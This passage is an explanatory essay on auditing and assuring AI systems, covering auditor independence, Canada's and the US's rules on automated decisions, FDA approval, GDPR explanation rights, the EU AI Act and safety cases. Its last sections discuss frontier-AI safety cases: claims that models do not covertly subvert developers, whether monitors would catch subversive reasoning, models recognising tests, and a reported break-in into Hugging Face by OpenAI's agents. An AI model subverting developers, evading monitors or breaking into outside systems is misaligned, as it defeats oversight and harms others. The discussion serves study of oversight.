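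Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Each report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and a new model or serious incident would trigger another review. Local Law 144 allows a year between audits, during which a vendor may change its tool several times.

The criterion is less settled. Auditors would compare a company with its own published claims and safety policies, with regulations, and with the industry's best practices. An audit against a company's own policy can establish that the company followed it, but the company wrote the policy, and a vague policy is easier to follow than a strict one. Regulations could supply firmer criteria. Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors addresses a different problem by letting buyers look up who offers audits, though a listing is little evidence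 of the quality of an auditor's work.

The federal commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so a company unhappy with its auditor's findings could withdraw.

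Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could have much closer access to records and staff than an auditor who visits once a year. But after months in the same office, they could also come to share the company's point of view. Their usefulness will depend partly on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes and on who can dismiss them.

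### Who pays the auditor?

Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors who helped develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor known for harsh reports may find it hard to get the next contract.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but those auditors must now satisfy the board's inspectors as well.

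Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait for a period before moving between auditors and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would probably gain from a larger market for audits, though some of the proposed rules would restrict auditors.

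These measures leave the basic payment arrangement in place, and the paper calls for urgent study of alternatives. Another field provides good evidence that changing the arrangement works. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and these factories reduced their pollution.

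The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and whether their work was rechecked all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. A hiring law could copy all of them fairly easily. Employers would pay into a common fund, the city would assign the auditors, and a second auditor would recalculate some of the impact ratios from the original records.

Frontier developers are harder to audit this way. Only a few organisations have the necessary expertise, so random assignment would mean choosing from a very short list, and some on it may already work for the developer. Rechecking also works best when there is a right answer, as when two inspectors measure the same chimney and should get nearly the same reading. Two competent auditors could study the same company and disagree in good faith about whether its safety precautions are adequate.

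## What must an AI system show before governments allow or accept its decisions?

When auditors disagree, someone with authority has to decide what is good enough. Governments have tried four ways of doing this: giving orders to their own departments, approving products before sale, giving rights to people affected by a decision, and sorting AI systems into risk classes with duties for each. These approaches differ in whether they require reasons, test results or only a procedure.

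### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2020. The directive covers systems that make decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only support an officer's decision.

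If the lender were a Canadian federal agency, it would have to complete a questionnaire and publish the results before using its network. Private companies are exempt. The current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
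| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

A system that scores up to 25% of the possible risk points is in level I, up to 50% in level II, up to 75% in level III, and anything higher in level IV. The agency can earn up to 77 points on another 41 questions about precautions, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If it earns at least 80% of those points, the tool cuts the system's risk score by 15%. A system with 90 risk points (53%) would be in level III, but this cut would lower its score to 76.5 (45%) and move it to level II.

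The 2023 version of the directive attached these requirements to the levels:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published description | Notice and published description |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | By a person | By a person |
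| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. It must also explain its decisions. At the lowest level, a general description of common results on a website is enough. At higher levels, anyone who is refused must receive a plain-language explanation with the decision, without having to ask for it.

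Questions about the decision and its impact on people account for only about a third of the possible points. A system with the worst possible answers to those questions and no points elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That would put it at level II, where no person has to be involved, though a real system would also get points in other areas. Under the instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about the software it bought can therefore get a lower risk score than one that investigated it.

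### Did Canadian departments comply?

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* later counted two. The number has since grown, but nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders cannot tell how many assessments are missing.

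The World Privacy Forum also reports that officials think assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists help write them. IT departments often wrote the early assessments alone, and their staff may know little about human rights or administrative law.

A Canadian government review in 2022 found that the directive had no criteria for a meaningful explanation and didn't require departments to justify automating a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in April 2023 added measures on explanation, bias testing and peer review, and the questionnaire gained questions about the reasons for automation. Further amendments in June 2025 aimed to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

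The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes a proposal for the 2025 revision that departments record complaints and every case in which a person overrode the system. These records would help show whether people are really making the decisions at levels III and IV. If officers almost never disagree with a system known to make mistakes, they are probably just approving its output. Ben Green studied 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The EU's data protection supervisor has also criticised common assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

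Canada's directive requires every department to follow set procedures and many to give reasons for individual decisions. Departments must test for bias and monitor outcomes, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. The evidence so far covers the number and quality of the assessments departments have published. It doesn't show whether fewer people receive a wrong decision.

### The American memorandum

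In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies apply this definition rather than a scoring system. They must test high-impact systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and seek feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

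Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum emphasizes testing before use more than the Canadian directive does, although an agency without access to a vendor's model can test it by sending it queries. It does not require agencies to give individuals reasons for a decision, so B could ask for a human review but might not know what to argue.

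The deadline passed in April 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect. Even if an agency says it has complied, its tests may be poor.

### A medical device that had to pass a trial

Ridley's list of possible regulators includes an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for algorithms. The FDA already regulates algorithms that diagnose disease. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. IDx-DR was the first device the FDA had authorised to make such a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's result is a recommendation to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in a year.

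Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues published the trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, where the staff who took the photographs had never done so before. An independent reading centre used more detailed images to determine which patients had the disease. The researchers compared the system's results with the centre's for 819 patients.

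| | Software: see a specialist | Software: rescreen in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the test detects. The device detected 173 of 198, or 87%. Specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly clears, which was 556 of 621, or 90%. After adjusting for how the trial recruited patients, the published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%. The device met both targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

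The trial avoided several problems with the Epic sepsis model. It took place in the kind of clinic where doctors would use the device, the definition of disease didn't depend on what doctors had already noticed, and the researchers set the targets before seeing the results.

The FDA didn't require the software to give each patient reasons. That seems acceptable for this device, because a patient with a positive result goes to a specialist who can examine the eye. Of the 238 positive results, 65 were false alarms, and a second examination should catch most of those. B has no comparable second test, so B needs reasons more than the patients do. The 25 patients whom the device wrongly cleared are worse off, since neither they nor their doctors would know anything was wrong.

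Some evidence also suggests that the device helps patients. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the AI examination at their regular clinic completed it, whereas only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had the examination within six months. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorised the device. Because the trial compared a convenient examination with a referral, it does not show the value of requiring approval.

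### How typical was this trial?

Most AI devices reach the US market with less evidence. A manufacturer can usually get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 126 described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation, and 93 didn't mention testing at more than one site. FDA clearance therefore gives a hospital much less evidence about a device than a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

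The FDA's authority also doesn't guarantee that the agency reviews a tool before hospitals use it. The FDA authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in 2024, years after hundreds of hospitals had started using Epic's sepsis model.

### Approving changes in advance

Approval is difficult for software that its developers keep improving. Reviewing every new version would make patients wait for improvements, but without further reviews they would soon be using versions that regulators had never checked. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device, has three parts.

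1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on new images or making it work with another camera.
2. A protocol that specifies the data, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then release a version that meets the protocol without another submission. A change outside the plan may still need one.

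The protocol has to limit the chance that an inadequate version passes by luck. Suppose it requires a new version to detect the disease in at least 85% of 200 patients who have it. A version whose true sensitivity has fallen to 82% would pass about one time in six. If the company tried five such versions, each on 200 new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 57%. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or raises the required detection rate after each failure.

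This design mainly requires test results, and the plan requires them for future versions too. It works best when doctors can agree on what a correct answer is. A lender would find it harder to run such a trial, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### A right to know the reasons

European law gives B a more direct route. An older EU directive already regulated automated decisions, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has extended the protection since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions,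 people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "obtain an explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no such right.

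The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

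A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

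The EU Court instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company also couldn't use its system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

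For B, "with savings of 20,000, we would have approved the loan" is an explanation of this kind, but a list of Shapley values is not. The words "actually applied" could also cause trouble for lenders that use after-the-fact explanations. If an imitation model attributes the decision partly to income, but the real network didn't use income, the lender has presumably not met its duty, however readable the explanation is. The judgment doesn't discuss particular XAI methods, so other courts will have to settle this.

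### Who checks the explanation?

An explanation can also be false. The court in Vienna had good reason to worry about this after seeing CK's excellent credit information, and it asked whether she must receive enough to verify what the company told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that she can check her own data, including the credit profile that led to the refusal, and that the company must explain why that profile differed from the result it sent her. The Court of Justice didn't endorse the expert's full list, so CK can't necessarily test the explanation against other people's scores.

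Dun & Bradstreet had also refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a law because the interests must be weighed case by case.

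This seems a sensible compromise because the company doesn't have to show its method to competitors but can't avoid scrutiny by declaring it secret. Much depends on whether the authority has staff who can judge if a convincing explanation is also faithful.

The right is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A company might try to avoid it by buying a score from someone else and having an employee give the final approval. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA that makes this harder. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, B may still have no right to this information.

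The GDPR requires reasons for a decision, but mostly leaves the accuracy of the model to other rules. It is hard to tell how well this works for ordinary applicants, because there seem to be no reliable figures on how many ask for an explanation or get a useful one. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. The EU Court gave its judgment in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for more than five years, but later applicants can now rely on the judgment.

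### State v. Loomis

American courts gave Eric Loomis less information about a more serious decision. Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret. He also objected that the tool used data about groups and took his sex into account.

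In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. It held that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Judges may consider such scores, but must not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, or treat them as the determining factor in a sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn in writing, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

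The ruling required a procedure, but not reasons or test results. One of the warnings said that nobody had yet completed a validation study of the tool on Wisconsin's population. The *Harvard Law Review* argued in 2017 that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they don't indicate how much to discount a score. A judge can't easily work that out without knowing how often the tool is wrong, and for whom.

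CK's right to an explanation of Dun & Bradstreet's credit score came from the GDPR, a data protection statute, while Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process in his unsuccessful challenge to the secrecy of COMPAS. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal sentencing, for which the EU has separate data protection rules. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. An American can therefore be entitled to more detailed reasons for a refused loan than for the risk score in a sentencing report.

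### Europe's duties by risk class

The EU's AI Act combines several of these demands and varies them with the risk. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and leaves most low-risk systems alone. It sets specific duties for two groups in between.

Under the lighter duties, a company must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must label certain artificial images and recordings. These disclosures prevent some kinds of deception but don't explain any decision.

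The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used for credit, hiring, education and public benefits. The developer must manage the system's risks, test it, keep technical documentation and design it for human oversight. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and give the organisation using it enough information to interpret the output. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own compliance, so there is usually no review before sale like the FDA's.

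Article 86 also gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and other EU law doesn't already provide it.

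Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It would still apply if a loan officer refused B after considering the network's score along with other evidence. But the requirement to explain "the role of the AI system" could prove vague. A lender might say that the score was one of several factors and that B's finances were the main element, which would give B nothing to act on. Courts could read Article 86 in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and require more, but they have not yet had to decide this.

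### When do the duties start?

The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
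| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

B probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. But Article 86 itself is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so one could argue that it already applies.

Even after the deadline, a system already on the market generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore gain by buying a network before the deadline and changing it as little as possible. The FDA's change plans, by contrast, make it easier to improve an approved product.

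As written, the AI Act requires reasons, test results and procedure. Its high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there is no evidence of how well they work. Companies may have started to prepare, but the delay also gives them a reason to wait.

Until then, B has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would make it easier for the lender to refuse loans automatically. The Commission also proposed letting companies reject requests for information from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts read that, a lender might try to use it against an applicant who wants the reasons for a refusal as evidence in a discrimination case.

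## How are proofs, tests and approvals combined in one argument?

The AI Act requires reasons, test results and procedures, but a developer that has produced all three still has to show that together they establish that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. An assurance case starts from a top claim, breaks it into sub-claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. It also states its assumptions and should answer the most serious challenges to every part.

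*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. The best-known example is North Sea oil, where an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry then recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator writes the safety case because it knows the platform best, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

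The US military has a similar three-step arrangement for simulations: verification, validation and accreditation. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) quotes the Defense Department's 1995 definitions of the first two. Validation here means determining how accurately a simulation represents what it simulates. In accreditation, a named authority officially accepts the model for one specific purpose. The authority might accept a missile simulation for training crews but reject it for deciding how many missiles to buy. Accreditation makes someone answerable for relying on the model, but it adds no new evidence about the model.

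### A network that advises pilots

Suppose an airline wants a small neural network to tell pilots whether a runway is long enough for take-off. The pilots enter the aircraft's weight, and instruments supply the wind and temperature. The top claim is that on at least 999 of every 1,000 take-offs, the network will not approve a runway that is too short according to the aircraft's flight manual.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
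|---|---|---|
| For every input in a stated region, the network never approves a runway that the manual rules out for those inputs | A proof by a verifier, like those for the ACAS Xu networks | At most 1% |
| On at least 999 of 1,000 take-offs, the inputs lie inside the region | Records of 3,000 take-offs, none outside it | At most 5% |
| The network on board is always one that has passed these checks | A change process that the regulator has approved | At most 2% |

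The doubt is the probability that a sub-claim is false. The 1% allows for a bug in the verifier or a rounding error. The 5% comes from the bound for error-free tests. With 3,000 clean records, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, but it takes some judgement to treat the remaining 5% as the doubt about this particular claim. The 2% is entirely a judgement about how reliably people follow the process.

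The doubts add up:

$$P(\text{at least one sub-claim is false}) \le 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.08.$$

To see why, imagine 100 equally likely situations. The proof is wrong in at most one of them, the claim about inputs in at most five, and the claim about changes in at most two. So at least one of the three is wrong in at most eight situations, and in fewer if the errors overlap. This limit holds even if the errors are related. Assuming they are independent would lower the airline's limit only slightly, from 8% to $1 - 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 7.8%.

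The airline can also use the sum to decide what to work on. A perfect proof would lower the total only to 7%, whereas halving the doubt about the inputs would lower it to 5.5%. But the method becomes useless for long arguments, because with 50 sub-claims and 2% doubt about each, the upper limit on the total doubt is 100%.

Even if the doubt were zero, the top claim would be weak by aviation's standards. Regulators generally want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. The airline would therefore need other protection, such as a conventional calculation that has to agree with the network.

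### Where a missing sub-claim hides

In March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus in Melbourne entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes into their take-off software instead of 362.9, so the software gave them settings for a much lighter aircraft. Its tail struck the runway, and the Airbus ran past the end before it climbed away. It later landed safely.

The same typing error would defeat the argument for the neural network. If the proof covers weights from 200 to 380 tonnes, 262.9 is well inside that range. The network gives the right answer for an aircraft of that weight, and it is an approved version. All three sub-claims are true, but the advice is still dangerous. The case lacks a sub-claim that the weight the pilots enter is the aircraft's actual weight.

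The 8% gives no warning of this because it covers only the sub-claims on the list. If the airline added the missing one and put the doubt about it at 10%, the total would rise to 18%. The gap was in the step from the three sub-claims to the top claim, which in most diagrams of assurance cases is just a line with no evidence attached. A reviewer can look for such gaps by assuming that every sub-claim is true and trying to describe a flight on which the top claim is false. A faulty thermometer would do it. (An error in the manual would not, because the top claim refers to the manual. That is the specification problem again.)

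*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that a safety argument begins by drawing a boundary around the system, and that the argument will miss some risks if the boundary is too small. For example, an airline's safety case has to deal with typing errors if the boundary is around the cockpit, but not if it is only around the software. A boundary can also be too big and include risks the designers can do little about, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway.

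### What aviation regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It published them for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they cover two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems collaborate with them. The take-off adviser would be level 1. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

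In a 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Much of what it asks for corresponds to the airline's three sub-claims:

- Verification and robustness testing concern how the network behaves inside the region.
- The declared domain tells the airline which inputs to look for in its records. EASA also wants the data to be representative, and 3,000 summer take-offs would say little about winter.
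- Configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use, supports the claim about changes. Performance monitoring can show when an approved version no longer works as expected.

The framework also calls for a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and the 2025 proposal covers human factors. Someone working on these parts should notice that pilots mistype weights. EASA warns that the framework's themes are most useful together and not as separate checklists. This is good advice, because each of the airline's three sub-claims would pass its own checklist. But the specifications are still proposals, so there is no record yet of whether using them catches such gaps.

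### How frontier developers argue

Unlike the take-off adviser, which has a few inputs and a manual that defines the right answer, a large language model accepts almost any text and has no such manual. Even so, developers have begun to write safety arguments for these models too.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In it, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear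 power.

Some of the guidelines call for tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and have versions of the model attack the systems meant to contain it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, so their boundary, in Long's sense, is rather narrow.

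Other guidelines require judgement. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists written dissents describing how a run could go wrong, a complete account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The approval resembles military accreditation, except that everyone who gives it works for the developer. Mowshowitz would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto as well. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

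By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, which is when a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims and the description of Apollo's access.

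| Claim | Main evidence | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | Whether a reward for subversion would be visible in them |
| Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion | Tests | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| No model has attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records | Whether the monitors would have noticed |
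| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitoring | Whether real subversion would look like the test cases |

These four claims depend heavily on each other. For example, if subversive reasoning is hard to detect, clean records of internal use mean little. Multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore be a mistake, though adding the probabilities that each is false would still give a safe upper bound on the chance that at least one is false. The argument also seems to lack a sub-claim needed to conclude that a model *will not* subvert its developers, because the claims about tests and internal use concern what it has done so far.

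### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its arguments as Risk Reports and has asked METR to review parts of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A review like this can reveal weak reasoning, but it can't establish whether the report's evidence is accurate or complete.

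For a second review, METR had much more evidence, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The reviewers therefore accepted the top claim while doubting an important part of the argument. This can be reasonable if other evidence supports the conclusion, but an early-warning threshold isn't much use if the developer and its reviewers can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

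METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's team partly disagreed about this, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. So measurements support the claim about speed, but concluding from it that the risk of a catastrophe is low requires judgement.

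None of these arguments appears to rest on a proof about a whole model. Verifiers can't handle networks of this size, and nobody has defined subversion precisely enough for a verifier to check.

### Looking only for good news

People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. He concluded that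 a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is *unsafe*. Defenders of assurance cases have built a similar check into the method by requiring defeaters, which are written reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. A defeater can be an objection to a claim ("pilots mistype weights"), to the evidence ("all the records are from summer") or to the step between them ("the airline is about to start flying to a hotter airport"). The people who write the case have to answer each defeater or admit that it stands. OpenAI's written dissents serve much the same purpose.

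This makes it harder to ignore an objection once someone has raised it, but people convinced that a system is safe may raise only objections they can answer. The usual remedy is to bring in independent challengers, but formal independence does not guarantee that they will challenge enough. Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, for being too compliant.

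The frontier developers' new arrangements with outside evaluators are an improvement but have some gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR now has "employee-like access" and will publish its results. At OpenAI, Apollo can report unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but nothing else. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

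Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He considers a stricter scheme, in which a developer must halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so he expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements. Under pressure to let development continue, they would approve dangerous models and falsely reassure the public.

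Without a compelling case, an auditor could refuse approval, which is the purpose of the scheme. But Westover has a point about the pressure to approve, because an auditor with no agreed standard will find it hard to defend an expensive refusal. He also points out that a scheme that only blocks dangerous releases does nothing about people who steal a company's research and use it to build a dangerous model. A safety case for one model could be entirely correct without covering that risk.
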